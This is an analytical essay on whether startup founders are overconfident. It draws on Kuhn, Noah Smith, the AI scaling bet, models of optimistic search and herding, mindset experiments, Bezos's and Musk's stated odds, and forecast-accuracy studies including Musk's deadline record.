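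Some of this carries over to other subjects. The founder of a payments company may see shoppers cutting back weeks before it shows up in official statistics, and so know something useful about the economy. But the same founder has no private knowledge of how a virus spreads. They could bet on their view of inflation by trading government bonds, but they would be competing with thousands of professionals who study little else.

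### Throwing away what one knows

Ben Kuhn, a programmer, argues in *Be less scared of overconfidence* that people are too afraid of being overconfident. He describes choosing at 22 between two start-ups, Theorem, where he worked, and Wave, which wanted to hire him. Both paid partly in shares. He didn't think he had any business disagreeing with top venture capitalists, so he valued the shares at the prices they had paid, which made Theorem's worth more. Seven years later, the Wave shares were worth far more.

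The investors had set those prices after a couple of one-hour meetings. Kuhn had worked at Theorem for a year, and his partner had worked at Wave for nine months. He knew that Theorem was struggling to grow while Wave was adding users at one of the fastest rates its investors had ever seen. (He chose Wave anyway, for other reasons.)

Kuhn objects that people keep using rules such as "experts are usually right" and "90% of start-ups fail" after they have learned a lot about a question, and so ignore what they know. The rules work well for someone who knows little and has no time to learn. Astral Codex Ten's *The Security Guard* describes a guard who is right 99.9% of the time but useless, because he assumes every noise is the wind.

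Kuhn also thinks that people who do adjust a base rate usually adjust it too little. Someone might start from a 10% chance of success and raise it to 15% because the founders seem determined. Whether that is enough depends on how strong the evidence is:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of seeing this evidence if the start-up will succeed}}{\text{chance of seeing it if the start-up will fail}}$$

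Suppose a start-up has a 10% chance of success, which is odds of one to nine. Suppose also, to invent some numbers, that 30% of start-ups that will succeed grow tenfold in a year, and only 2% of those that will fail do. Such growth is 15 times as common among the successes, so seeing it multiplies the odds by 15 and should raise the estimate from 10% to about 63%. If 90% of the successes have determined founders, but so do 60% of the failures, determination should raise the estimate only to about 14%. Kuhn is right that particular facts can justify a huge adjustment, but those facts must be rare among failures.

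He concedes that most people who think they know better than all the experts are wrong. One reader replied that the essay suffers from survivorship bias, since people whose start-up shares became worthless are less likely to write about trusting their own judgment. Another wrote that after enough failures a person can no longer trust their judgment at all.

*Be less scared of overconfidence* also gives some guidance on when to disagree with a market. It lists four conditions that make prices hard to beat: trading is cheap, well-informed people have enough money to correct mistakes, they can get the relevant information, and they can profit from a wrong price. The market for start-ups falls short on most of these. Raising money takes months, for instance, and nobody can bet against an overpriced start-up. The government bond market comes much closer to meeting them. Kuhn's argument therefore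 gives founders a good reason to trust their own judgment about a young company they know well, but much less reason to trust their own inflation forecast over the one implied by bond prices.

His other main example, which is further from business, is from January 2020, when people he followed on Twitter were worried about a new disease in Wuhan and prominent experts made fun of them. Kuhn reasoned that a disease which grows exponentially and spreads before people feel ill would be very hard to stop, and he thought about stocking up on beans. He relied on public information, a simple model and his sense that the experts weren't answering the best arguments for worrying. So an outsider can sometimes reason well from public facts, though Kuhn picked this example after he knew how it had turned out.

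### What outsiders bring

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks Ballantyne's criticism of epistemic trespassing covers the harms but leaves out the benefits. In Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he also asks who gets to decide who is trespassing. Usually the members of a field decide, and they can all be wrong together. His examples are string theorists, who for years promised experimental tests that never came, and a school of economists who won Nobel prizes with models that bore little resemblance to reality, then gave bad advice in the financial crisis.

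Outsiders bring new ideas to a field. Smith cites a study in which researchers asked hundreds of roofers, carpenters and inline skaters how to get people to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group came up with more novel solutions for the other groups' fields than for its own. Outsiders also compete with insiders, as Nate Silver did when he moved from baseball statistics to election forecasting. And they don't need the approval of the field's members. The journalist Zeynep Tufekci contradicted official advice early in the Covid pandemic by arguing that masks were useful, and the experts later admitted she was right.

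Smith accepts that these benefits have to be weighed against the harm done by cranks who played down the virus or spread false claims about vaccines.

But the benefits Smith describes go to society, and they don't give any particular outsider a reason to feel certain. If twenty outsiders each offer a different explanation and one is correct, everybody may be better off for having heard them all. If each was 90% sure, nineteen were still badly overconfident. So Smith gives founders a good defence for speaking up about medicine or economics, or for paying for an unusual experiment, but a much weaker one for being sure of the answer.

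### The bet on scaling

The founders of today's leading artificial intelligence laboratories have a strong claim to have known something others did not. Sam Altman, Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015. Hao (2020) reported in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI’s Bid to Save the World* that its employees voted every year on when artificial general intelligence would arrive, and that half of them bet it would come within 15 years. Researchers elsewhere were still debating whether machines with humanlike abilities were possible.

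Hao described two main theories of how to build such a machine. One was that the necessary techniques already existed and researchers only had to combine them and scale them up, with bigger networks and more computing power. The other was that deep learning, the dominant technique, wouldn't be enough and someone would have to invent a new approach. Most researchers fell somewhere in between, while OpenAI leaned heavily towards scaling.

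That May, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times the size of its predecessor. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and an early believer in scaling, remembers people scoffing at the waste, and cites "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper" as the consensus view. Half a year later, OpenAI's paper had won an award and researchers were saying they had expected its success. Gwern was on the winning side, so he may exaggerate how foolish the other side was. But serious doubts continued. According to New Savanna, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in a 2022 paper that language models would hit a wall. By then, several of GPT-3's creators, including Dario Amodei, had left to found Anthropic, which made much the same bet on scaling.

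In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was on course to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

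By mid-August, OpenAI's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday its human researchers put in. People still chose what to work on, and they had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

These two predictions don't show the same thing. Altman's forecast was partly a promise, like a ship date, so it is mostly evidence of good execution. The earlier bet on scaling is better evidence of understanding. If bigger networks had stopped improving in 2021, no amount of effort at OpenAI would have made the bet correct. (Much of the credit belongs to the laboratory's researchers, and not only to its founders.)

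The founders' insight about scaling concerned one technology, and it was narrower than it may seem. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, quoted in New Savanna, says that scaling laws are observations that have held up so far, like the long rise in the power of computer chips, and not laws of physics. If he is right, the founders took a trend more seriously than other people did. That isn't quite reasoning from first principles, though spending so much money on it took nerve.

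A defender could reply that understanding a technology this important is a way of understanding the world. Someone who expected in 2020 that machines would soon be doing research had a better idea of the coming decade than most economists did. That seems right, but someone can foresee a technology without knowing how to handle its effects. A person who foresaw in 1900 that ordinary families would own cars knew something very important about the twentieth century, but had no special knowledge of how to design a city or prevent road deaths.

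OpenAI is much less sure about what comes next. It wrote in the same announcement that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully takes over its own improvement. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning that weekend about the growing dangers and called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

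### Telling true secrets from false ones

But a false secret feels exactly like a true one. After reading Thiel's chapter, the founder who writes High Tech in the Hub (2015) claimed to have secrets too, "essential truths" about the company's market, some of which people ignored even though they were obvious when stated aloud. The founder may be right, but one who was completely mistaken about the market would have written the same thing.

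Other people's disbelief doesn't help to distinguish a true secret from a crackpot theory. Every true secret meets with disbelief, or it wouldn't be a secret, but so does nearly every crackpot theory. According to Masters, Thiel told his students that investors who don't believe in secrets or plans will always undervalue a company with a good secret plan. A founder whom forty investors have turned down could take comfort in that even if the plan is bad.

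Defenders of special insight reasonably reply that founders can test it by making bets and dated forecasts. Suppose a founder gives a 60% chance to events that most informed people think are only 20% likely. Each time one happens, the odds that the founder's estimates are right, rather than everyone else's, triple, since 60% is three times 20%. Each time one fails to happen, the odds halve, since 40% is half of 80%. If six out of ten such forecasts come true, the odds shift by about 46 to one in the founder's favour. If only two do, they shift by about 28 to one against. Ten unusual forecasts can therefore provide strong evidence, provided they don't all depend on the same event.

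A founder's company is also a bet, but its success depends on execution as well as understanding, so forecasts of next year's inflation or the course of an epidemic are a better test of understanding. Some of the people Kuhn mentions passed such a test in early 2020, when they made a lot of money by buying options that would pay out if American shares fell.

Judging a founder's insight also requires a complete record of their opinions, including the wrong ones. A founder with forty opinions, each given a 20% chance of being right, would be right about eight of them on average even if those estimates were accurate, and a list of only those eight would look impressive.

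## The case that overconfidence helps founders even when it is false

The remaining defence of overconfidence is that it can benefit even a founder who does badly on every test of insight, because false beliefs can get people to start companies and stick with them.

People who make this case often cite SpaceX. According to SpaceNews, Musk said before the company's first rocket flew in 2006 that he would be inclined to give up if he couldn't manage a successful launch in three tries. By the third try, he regretted saying it. That rocket failed too. In an interview shortly afterwards, quoted in the blog post *Elon Musk’s determination* (2012), he said, "We must get to orbit eventually, and we will," and added that it might take one, two or three more tries. The fourth rocket reached orbit. Musk says in Stanford eCorner's *Overcoming Setbacks and Saving Tesla* (2015) that it was the last launch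 the company could afford.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks SpaceX and Tesla would probably have failed with any other founder (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Anderson (2012) claims in *Elon Musk's Mission to Mars* that entrepreneurs' capacity for self-delusion matters more than their willingness to take risks.

Andreessen also describes being inspired by a video of SpaceX's early rockets exploding one after another. But the video is inspiring only because a later rocket flew. Many founders must have ignored their own rule about when to quit and then lost everything, so SpaceX alone is not enough to support the argument.

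### Quitting later

*Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens when every founder is too optimistic.

Suppose a founder is trying out versions of a product. Each version is a small change from the one before, and these changes raise or lower the product's value at random, with an average effect of zero. The search costs money for as long as it lasts. The founder can stop at any time and launch the best version found so far, even if the latest one is much worse.

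Each founder wrongly believes that their own search tends to drift upwards. Each also knows that other founders believe the same about their own searches, and thinks the others are mistaken. In the terms used earlier, founders both overestimate their prospects and overplace themselves.

A bad version does no direct harm, because the founder can always launch the best one so far. But later versions have to regain the lost value before they can beat the best one, and that costs money. The founder should therefore stop searching once the latest version falls too far below the best. If the best version is worth 8 and the founder will tolerate a fall of 3, they stop when the latest version is worth 5 and launch the one worth 8.

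A founder who believes in an upward drift expects a quicker climb, and so tolerates a bigger fall before quitting. Howes and colleagues prove that more optimistic founders make better finds at every level, from the least successful founder to the most. They also prove that these founders' finds are more unequal, because the extra persistence adds most at the top.

Founders in the model care about how their find ranks against other people's, which makes them search longer still. Without that concern, the fall they tolerate is

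$$d = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu}\ln\left(\frac{c}{c-\mu}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much the value fluctuates, $c$ is the cost of searching per unit of time, and $\mu$ is the upward drift the founder wrongly believes in. The drift $\mu$ must be smaller than $c$, because a founder who expected the value to rise faster than the cost would never stop searching.

When $\sigma$ and $c$ both equal 1, the average best find is $d$ and the average search cost is $d^2$. The figures below are this report's calculations from the model and do not appear in the paper.

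| False optimism (μ) | Tolerated fall, and average best find | Average search cost | Average net gain | Net gain the founder expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 1.01 | 1.01 | about 0 | 0.63 |

A founder with false optimism of 0.8 searches four times as long as a founder with accurate beliefs and finds something twice as good. On average the search costs as much as the find is worth, so the founder breaks even instead of coming out 0.63 ahead as expected.

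In this simple version, false optimism always leaves the average founder who holds it worse off, because accurate beliefs already lead to the quitting point with the highest average net gain. Overconfidence produces a net benefit only if other people gain from what founders find. Suppose each find is worth as much to everyone else as it is to the founder. Raising false optimism from near 0 to 0.8 then lowers the average founder's net gain by 0.25 and raises everyone else's gain by 0.5.

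Even so, overconfident founders would make up most of any list of great successes. The chance of a find worth at least 3 is about 0.25% for a founder with accurate beliefs and about 5% for one with false optimism of 0.8. If the two kinds of founder were equally common, overconfident founders would make about 95% of those finds, even though as a group they had gained nothing from their overconfidence. The wild confidence of many famous founders is therefore poor evidence that confidence helps.

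Howes and colleagues compare their model with data from 46 countries. Those with more entrepreneurship tended to have more inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient and by the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th. This is weaker support than it seems, because false optimism doesn't affect either measure in the version of the model without rank. There, false optimism of 0.8 roughly doubles everybody's find, which widens the gaps between founders but leaves both measures unchanged.

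The share of people who said they had the ability to start a business predicted a country's rate of entrepreneurship better than any other measure tested. Willingness to take risks and fear of failure predicted almost nothing. This fits Anderson's remark about self-delusion, but people who say they could start a business may be right. In a country full of small firms, more people will have learned how to run one. The surveys don't measure how much of this confidence is overconfidence.

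### What other people learn from the overconfident

Overconfident people can also help others by revealing what they know. Bernardo and Welch's *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs* (2001) starts from the problem of herding, where people copy each other's choices and ignore their own information.

Suppose 25 people decide one after another whether to open a shop in a new town. The town is equally likely to be good or bad for business, and each person has an independent private hint that is right 60% of the time. If the first two people both open shops, the third should too, even with a hint that the town is bad, because two hints outweigh one. The same is true for everyone after that. The whole group then relies on two hints, which are wrong about 31% of the time when they agree. The majority of all 25 hints would be wrong only about 15% of the time, but nobody can see them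 all.

An overconfident person acts on their own private information instead of following the crowd, so everyone watching learns what that information was. Overconfident people also make more mistakes and fail more often. Bernardo and Welch conclude that a group does best with some overconfident members but not too many. The best share depends on the size of the group, how overconfident these members are, and how accurate everyone's private information is.

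Founders often have private information about their own market, so competitors can learn from one who opens a business against everyone's advice. They rarely have such information about something like an epidemic, so listeners usually learn nothing when a founder confidently contradicts epidemiologists on a podcast.

*Overconfident entrepreneurs*, a study of real businesses, found a similar mix of gains and losses. In its preliminary results, overconfident entrepreneurs invest more in innovation and on balance add economic value, but they are also more likely to borrow from informal lenders, who typically charge much more.

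### Doubt while choosing, confidence while doing

False optimism can help a person if it offsets another mistake. A contributor to the online discussion *Cognitive distortions of founders* suggests that if the chance of failure discourages people too easily, refusing to believe in failure may correct for that.

The model of Howes and colleagues can be adapted to show how false optimism could help a nervous founder. Such a founder might treat searching as twice as costly as it is. With accurate beliefs about the search itself, this founder quits after a fall of 0.25 and gains 0.19 on average. False optimism of about 1.6 would keep them going until a fall of 0.5 and raise their average gain to 0.25, the highest possible. But the optimism has to be about the right size, and if the founder's misery counts as a real loss, quitting early was sensible.

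Psychologists have made a broader version of this argument. Taylor and Brown (1988) argued in *Illusion and Well-Being* that most people have flattering illusions about themselves, their control over events and their future, and that these illusions seem to help them be happy and care about others. But people with such illusions might never notice bad news. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) addressed this problem in *Effects of Mindset on Positive Illusions* by proposing that the illusions fade while people are choosing a goal and grow stronger once they are pursuing it.

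In two of their studies, some students thought about a personal decision they hadn't yet made, such as whether to go to graduate school, and listed its likely consequences. Others took a project they had already decided on and planned when, where and how they would carry out each of five steps. In the second study, the students then compared themselves with the average student on 21 qualities, such as cheerfulness and academic ability. A total score of 84 meant a student felt exactly average. The students who planned scored 112, those who were choosing scored 96, and a comparison group that did neither exercise scored 103. Choosing therefore weakened the illusions but didn't remove them.

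Even if founders decide soberly whether to start a company and only then believe in it completely, they still have to make choices long after starting, such as whether to drop a product or close the company. Taylor and Gollwitzer's third study suggests that it is hard to weigh such choices soberly after committing to a project. They asked 80 male students in Munich to think over either an undecided question or a project they had already chosen. The undecided students thought of about as many disadvantages as advantages. Students who had chosen a project, but not begun it, thought of an average of 1.2 advantages and only 0.24 disadvantages, even though the instructions asked them whether they had made the right choice.

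*Cognitive distortions of founders* suggests holding regular meetings to consider everything as rationally as possible, and forbidding people to express doubt outside them. That might work for some companies, but judging by the Munich students, people don't always reconsider when invited to.

The illusions also extended to risks that effort can do little to change. Students who were planning a project thought they were less at risk than the average student from problems they could largely control, such as a drinking problem. They thought the same about heart disease and losing a limb, which other students had rated as uncontrollable. Keller and Gollwitzer (2017) report that both frames of mind carry over into later, unrelated tasks. So the optimism that helps founders carry out a plan might also distort their view of matters outside it. However, the students were judging their own lives within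 minutes of the exercise, which is very different from misjudging an economy.

None of these three studies tested whether the illusions helped anyone finish a project. Another pair of experiments found a possible drawback. In the first, reported in *The Role of Deliberative Versus Implemental Mindsets in Time Prediction*, people who had been planning gave earlier predictions for when they would complete their goals than people who had been weighing pros and cons. The second, smaller experiment only partly replicated this. If the effect is real, founders may be most optimistic about shipping dates just when they have to announce one.

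### Taking long odds knowingly

Galef thinks founders don't need false beliefs to succeed. She told Noahpinion that people overrate the benefits of such beliefs because they feel the benefits immediately, while the harm comes later, for instance from a flaw in the business plan that they failed to notice. Her main counterexamples are Bezos, who gave Amazon a 30% chance of success, and Musk, who gave Tesla and SpaceX 10% each. Both were still highly motivated. Galef attributes this to expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability), since success would be enormous and they could live with failure.

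Bezos has made much the same argument about business in general. Fortune (2019) reports that he compared it with baseball, where a batter can score at most four runs with one swing, while a success in business sometimes scores 1,000. A swing with a one-in-a-hundred chance of scoring 1,000 runs, and otherwise nothing, is worth ten runs on average, which is more than a guaranteed four. A batter can therefore have good reason to take that swing while knowing that they will probably miss.

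In Academy of Achievement's *Jeffrey P. Bezos*, he also says that expecting to fail made the work easier because it relieved the pressure of self-doubt. He says that pretending otherwise leads founders to do "strange and unnatural things". He thinks founders should use their early money to remove the biggest risks one at a time. A founder who was certain of success would have less reason to look for those risks.

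Bezos's estimate that Amazon had a 30% chance of success is fairly good evidence of what he believed, because he told investors about it before Amazon succeeded. His honesty may have cost him some money. Smith (2025) reports in *I had to take 60 meetings* that 40 of the 60 people Bezos approached turned him down, and that Bezos now thinks quoting them the odds may have been a little naive. He also thinks 30% was probably too high, so even Galef's best example of a realistic founder may have been somewhat overconfident.

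The evidence for Musk's 10% is weaker. He said "maybe 10%" in the 2015 Stanford clip and less than 10% in a 2018 talk reported in BBC's *Elon Musk*, and by then both companies had survived. Long odds also make a success look more impressive in hindsight. In his favour, Musk says he wouldn't let his friends invest in 2002 because he didn't want to lose their money. According to CBS News' *SpaceX CEO Elon Musk on putting boots on the moon and Mars*, he paid for SpaceX himself because he thought it would fail. But in his own essay, IEEE Spectrum's *Risky Business*, he writes that he didn't expect anyone to invest until he had shown some success, which would explain the same decision even if he had been optimistic. (He has also given odds in advance for single launches, such as about 75% for the first Falcon 9, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Reasonably Confident of Falcon 9 Launch Friday*.)

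The odds a founder gave at the start are also weak evidence of what they believed six years later. After the third failure in 2008, Musk promised that SpaceX would reach orbit even if it took three more tries, though by his own later account it had money for only one. Perhaps he expected to raise more, or was putting on a brave face. Or he may have been realistic when he chose to start SpaceX and overconfident while running it, much as Taylor and Gollwitzer would predict, so both sides of this argument can cite him.

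Expected monetary value doesn't describe either man's motives very well. In Spaceship's *Elon Musk transcript*, Musk says that rockets and cars would be near the bottom of any list of industries ranked by return for the risk. Bezos says he decided by imagining what he would regret at 80. When Musk had only about $40 million left in 2008, he split it between his two companies, at the risk of losing both, because he couldn't bring himself to choose. These decisions required caring a great deal about the companies, but not a false belief about the odds.

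Caring about other people's benefit can make a founder as persistent as false optimism does. In the simple version of the model, suppose a find is worth as much to other people as to the founder. A founder with accurate beliefs who values both benefits equally counts every find double, and does best to quit after a fall of 1.0. That founder knowingly gives up as much money as a selfish founder with false optimism of 0.8, who would quit at almost exactly the same point.

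If Bezos and Musk really believed the odds they gave, a founder can succeed without being sure of success, but most people may not be able to work that way. One reader of the Noahpinion interview had found it dispiriting, as a graduate student in mathematics, to keep trying proofs that probably wouldn't work. The reader suspects that most people find it much easier to delude themselves about the odds than to keep going when they know the odds are long.

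Long odds may be worse for employees than for founders. calv.info's *The Scout Mindset* describes founders asking how to motivate a team when the company will probably fail, and gives Galef's answer, which is expected value. But suppose a company has a 10% chance of being worth $1 billion and is otherwise worth nothing. A founder who owns 20% of it has a stake worth $20 million on average, while an employee with 0.1% has one worth $100,000, perhaps in return for years of lower pay. Expected value motivates the employee much less, so the founder has a reason to exaggerate the odds, though the employee has a good reason to want the truth.

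### Which false beliefs can help

These arguments defend a fairly narrow range of errors. In the model of Howes and colleagues, founders are wrong about where their search is heading, but they see the true value of every version they try and always launch the best one. If they misjudged those values too, they might launch a bad version, and more searching would not fix that.

Bezos says that in Amazon's early days, he and his staff packed orders on their hands and knees on a concrete floor. When his knees hurt, he announced that they needed knee pads. The person next to him said they needed packing tables, and Bezos thinks the tables doubled their productivity. He was determined enough to get the books shipped, but his team would have kept working at half the speed if nobody had corrected him.

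These arguments are a reasonable defence of founders' confidence in their ability to execute, but they give no reason to welcome mistakes about how the world works. A founder who is wrong about inflation may lose more money the longer they hold the belief. A false belief that people will want a product can help by keeping a founder going until they find something people do want, but only if the founder notices that nobody wants the current version.

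## Whether founders are overconfident about their own companies

Customers correct founders mainly about the founders' own companies, so overconfidence even there would suggest that founders are overconfident about other subjects too. Most of the evidence comes from small-business owners, though, and much less from founders who have built large companies.

### Odds out of ten

In 1988, Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 people who had recently become business owners. When asked for the odds that their business would succeed, 81% of the owners said seven out of ten or better, and 33% said ten out of ten. They thought other businesses like theirs had worse odds, and poorly prepared owners seemed just as optimistic as well-prepared ones.

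Even if the remaining 19% of owners had all put their chances at zero, the average estimate would be about 67%, so at least two-thirds of the businesses had to succeed for the owners to be right on average. Roughly half of new American businesses close within five years. But some owners close a business without having failed, for instance because they retire, and some may have counted a modest result as success. The third who were certain of success are harder to defend, because any of them who failed had ruled failure out.

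It costs nothing to sound hopeful in a survey. In an experiment published in 1999, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had students back their confidence with money. The students decided, round after round and without talking, whether to enter an imaginary market with room for only a few firms. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and every entrant who ranked too low to get a place lost $10. With $E$ entrants and $c$ places, the entrants' total profit was therefore

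$$50 - 10(E - c)$$

In a market with four places, the entrants as a group stopped making money once nine had entered. Chance decided the ranks in some rounds, and a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz, decided them in others.

More students entered when skill decided the ranks. Entry was highest in groups whose members had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, and these groups usually lost money in the skill rounds. Many of the volunteers expected the entrants to lose money overall but expected to make a profit themselves. They seem to have forgotten that the others had also signed up because they were good at quizzes. A brilliant programmer who leaves Google to start a company could make the same mistake about rivals who also left because they were brilliant programmers.

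### Forecast sales and actual sales

A better test is to compare founders' forecasts with their companies' results. In *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts* (2025), Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher did this for 18,060 forecasts from 6,594 American firms, and 94% of the people who ran these firms had founded them. The owners predicted the sales they would process through a large payments company over the next three months, and that company then supplied the actual figures. Most owners could earn a $25 gift card, and some up to $400, for a forecast within 10% of the actual figure.

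Only 18% of the forecasts were that close. On average the forecasts were too high in each of the survey's ten waves, which ran from early 2019 to early 2024 and so included both a deep recession and a recovery. Bloom and colleagues measured each error as

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{forecast} - \text{actual}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{forecast} + \text{actual})}$$

The average was 16%, which is about what a founder would score by forecasting $100,000 and selling $85,000.

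This formula can make an honest founder look optimistic. Suppose sales are equally likely to be $50,000 or $150,000, and the founder forecasts the average, $100,000. The error is 67% if sales come in low and minus 40% if they come in high, so on average the founder appears 13% too optimistic despite making no mistake. A founder who instead forecasts the middle of the likely outcomes avoids this problem if sales are as likely to double as to halve. Bloom and colleagues say that for most firms the average, the middle and the likeliest figure were nearly the same, judging by the range of outcomes the owners described. But those ranges were too narrow, so this only partly rules out the problem, and the true average optimism may be smaller than 16%.

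The evidence of overprecision is strong. Owners also gave their lowest and highest scenarios for sales, and 39% of the results fell outside that range. The probabilities they assigned to their scenarios implied a variance only about half that of the actual results. The 39% figure alone would be weaker evidence, because some owners may not have meant "lowest" as an absolute floor.

Individual founders differed greatly. Among 457 firms that made at least eight sales forecasts, a tenth overestimated by an average of 51% or more, and another tenth underestimated by an average of 37% or more. Owners also tended to repeat their errors, and a forecast that was too high could help predict another one more than two years later. So many founders consistently underestimate their own sales, and the average for founders is a poor guide to any particular one.

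Most of these businesses were far smaller than a successful technology company. The typical firm had two employees and took in $72,000 a year. Larger firms in the study made better forecasts, but that doesn't show that their founders had better judgment or were less optimistic, since specialists may have made the forecasts. According to a survey cited by Bloom and colleagues, 45% of American firms with at least 500 employees have professional sales forecasters, compared with 7% of firms with fewer than ten.

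Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, followed about 1,000 entrepreneurs in Utah for 13 months. Those who received no special help overestimated the next month's revenue growth by five percentage points. Founders of firms at least seven years old did little better, typically overestimating by four points. (The paper compounds the five points into 80% a year, but founders who are too hopeful about each coming month may not be that hopeful about the year.) When asked for ranges that would contain the true figure 80% of the time, the entrepreneurs gave ranges 21 percentage points too narrow.

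Finance chiefs at major corporations do no better on this last measure. Their ranges were 27.7 points too narrow, according to an earlier study that Yang and colleagues cite. But large firms in another survey did not overestimate their sales on average. Founders of small firms therefore seem more optimistic about sales than corporate managers, but about as sure of their forecasts.

### Founders who run large companies

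*Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) is the best-known study of more successful founders. It compares them with hired chief executives, using data from 2008 to 2012 on the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium-sized and smaller American public companies. Founders scored as more overconfident on all four measures the study used.

Two of the measures are about tone. Founders used fewer negative words than hired executives in their personal tweets and when talking to investors on earnings calls, and company performance didn't seem to explain the difference. But tone is a poor guide to what someone expects. Some people are cheerful by temperament, some have a press officer who edits what they say, and a founder with a great product on the way has good reason to avoid gloomy words. These measures are closer to the social confidence that Galef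 describes than to certainty about anything in particular.

Earnings forecasts are better evidence because they can be checked against results. Founder-led companies were more likely to forecast too high. However, executives often forecast low on purpose so that results will beat the forecast. An honest forecaster would be too high about half the time and would look overconfident by comparison. Several people also contribute to a company's forecast, and the chief executive may not have chosen the number.

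The last measure is how chief executives use their stock options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. If that price is $20 and the shares trade at $50, the executive can buy at $20, sell at $50 and keep the $30. Most executives have good reason to do so fairly early, because their salary and reputation already depend on the same company. An executive who keeps the option may think the shares are worth more than $50. Founders held on to their options more than hired executives did.

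A founder can hold options for other reasons, though. A billionaire can afford the risk and may not want employees to see the boss cashing out. The founder may also be right about the shares. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) compared the measure with detailed assessments of chief executives' personalities. Executives who held their options had many of the traits people usually associate with overconfidence but scored lower on general ability, as did those whose earnings forecasts marked them as overconfident. So both measures seem to detect something like overconfidence, though they may partly detect poor management.

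Hired executives are not a good benchmark for calibration either. According to the University of Iowa, researchers measured the confidence of 3,300 chief executives by their stock options and by how journalists described them, and classified between 36% and 51% of them as overconfident each year. The more confident executives issued more earnings forecasts and were more likely to get them wrong.

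None of the four measures by itself shows that founders are too optimistic, rather than just more optimistic than other people. A study of annual reports comes closer. Bradley Hendricks, Mark Lang and Kenneth Merkley counted positive and negative words in 11,285 reports from 2,061 companies that had gone public between 1997 and 2013, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Through the eyes of the founder*. Founders led the company in about 30% of cases, and their reports were more positive. Share prices rose with a positive tone whether or not a founder was in charge. But the shares of founder-led companies, unlike those of other companies, tended to perform worse later when the tone had been more positive, which suggests that investors had believed some optimism that the business didn't justify.

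It's unclear how much of that optimism was the founder's own. Hendricks doubts that chief executives write these 200-page documents themselves, and suggests that founders may influence the contents through the people they hire.

Lee and colleagues cite a survey of 108 founders and other managers at young companies, in which the founders were more confident than people who had joined later. This is some evidence that founders differ from other managers even before their companies grow, and that working at a start-up doesn't fully explain their confidence.

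The S&P 1500 also includes restaurant chains and clothing shops, so the results of Lee and colleagues aren't specific to technology. The study could only include founders who were still in charge. Boards sometimes replace founders who can't adapt to running a large company, and if the most reckless founders had already left, the study would understate how overconfident founders tend to be.

### Elon Musk's deadlines

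Elon Musk has the best-documented record of any individual founder. In June 2026, The New York Times published an analysis of more than 69,000 of his posts and public comments over 15 years. According to NDTV, the analysis found 602 business goals with deadlines. Musk met 19% of them on time and 35% late or not at all. Another 33% couldn't be verified because they were too vague or nobody had published an update, and 13% weren't due yet.

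Among the goals that the newspaper could judge, he met about 35% on time. His rate for all goals that had come due was between 22%, if he met none of the unverifiable ones, and 60%, if he met them all. He would have needed to meet about three-quarters of the unverifiable goals to reach 50%, which seems unlikely because companies are usually quick to announce when they hit a target.

Greenberg and Travis M. reported a lower figure in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?* (Clearer Thinking, 2025). Of the 43 predictions by Musk they found whose deadlines had passed, seven (16%) had come true on time.

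| Topic | Predictions | True on time |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla or other cars | 17 | 2 |
| SpaceX | 10 | 2 |
| Society | 6 | 2 |
| Neuralink (brain implants) | 2 | 1 |
| The Boring Company (tunnels) | 2 | 0 |
| Covid | 2 | 0 |
| Twitter/X | 2 | 0 |
| AI | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 7 |

Most of these groups are too small to compare. But Tesla's car predictions only partly explain the poor result, since leaving them out raises the share to just 19%.

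A low success rate doesn't prove that someone was overconfident, because they might have thought their predictions were long shots. But Musk wrote in 2024 that he generally aims for the date he has a 50% chance of meeting, so that half his predictions should be early and half late. If each of the 43 predictions had an independent 50% chance of being right, the chance of getting seven or fewer right would be about one in 220,000.

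Musk's predictions aren't independent, and the way Greenberg and Travis M. found them could also have skewed the result. They searched X for words such as "predict" and "will", looked through news stories and interviews, and asked an AI research tool to find as many predictions as it could without favouring right or wrong ones. They checked everything by hand and left out predictions that were trivial or that Musk could easily make come true, such as that Tesla will announce something on Thursday. Journalists may write more about his failures, which would make those easier to find. But for his real rate to be 50%, the search would have had to miss 29 correct predictions and no wrong ones. Thousands of people saw an early version and could suggest additions, and the result hardly changed.

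Scoring choices that seem minor can matter more. Hudson Labs (2026), a company that sells research tools to investors, lists Musk's predictions about Tesla. In January 2020 he said that Tesla should comfortably deliver more than 500,000 cars that year. It delivered 499,550, which Hudson Labs counts as a miss. Hudson Labs also counts three misses for one battery event, because Musk gave three different dates for it before it took place in September 2020.

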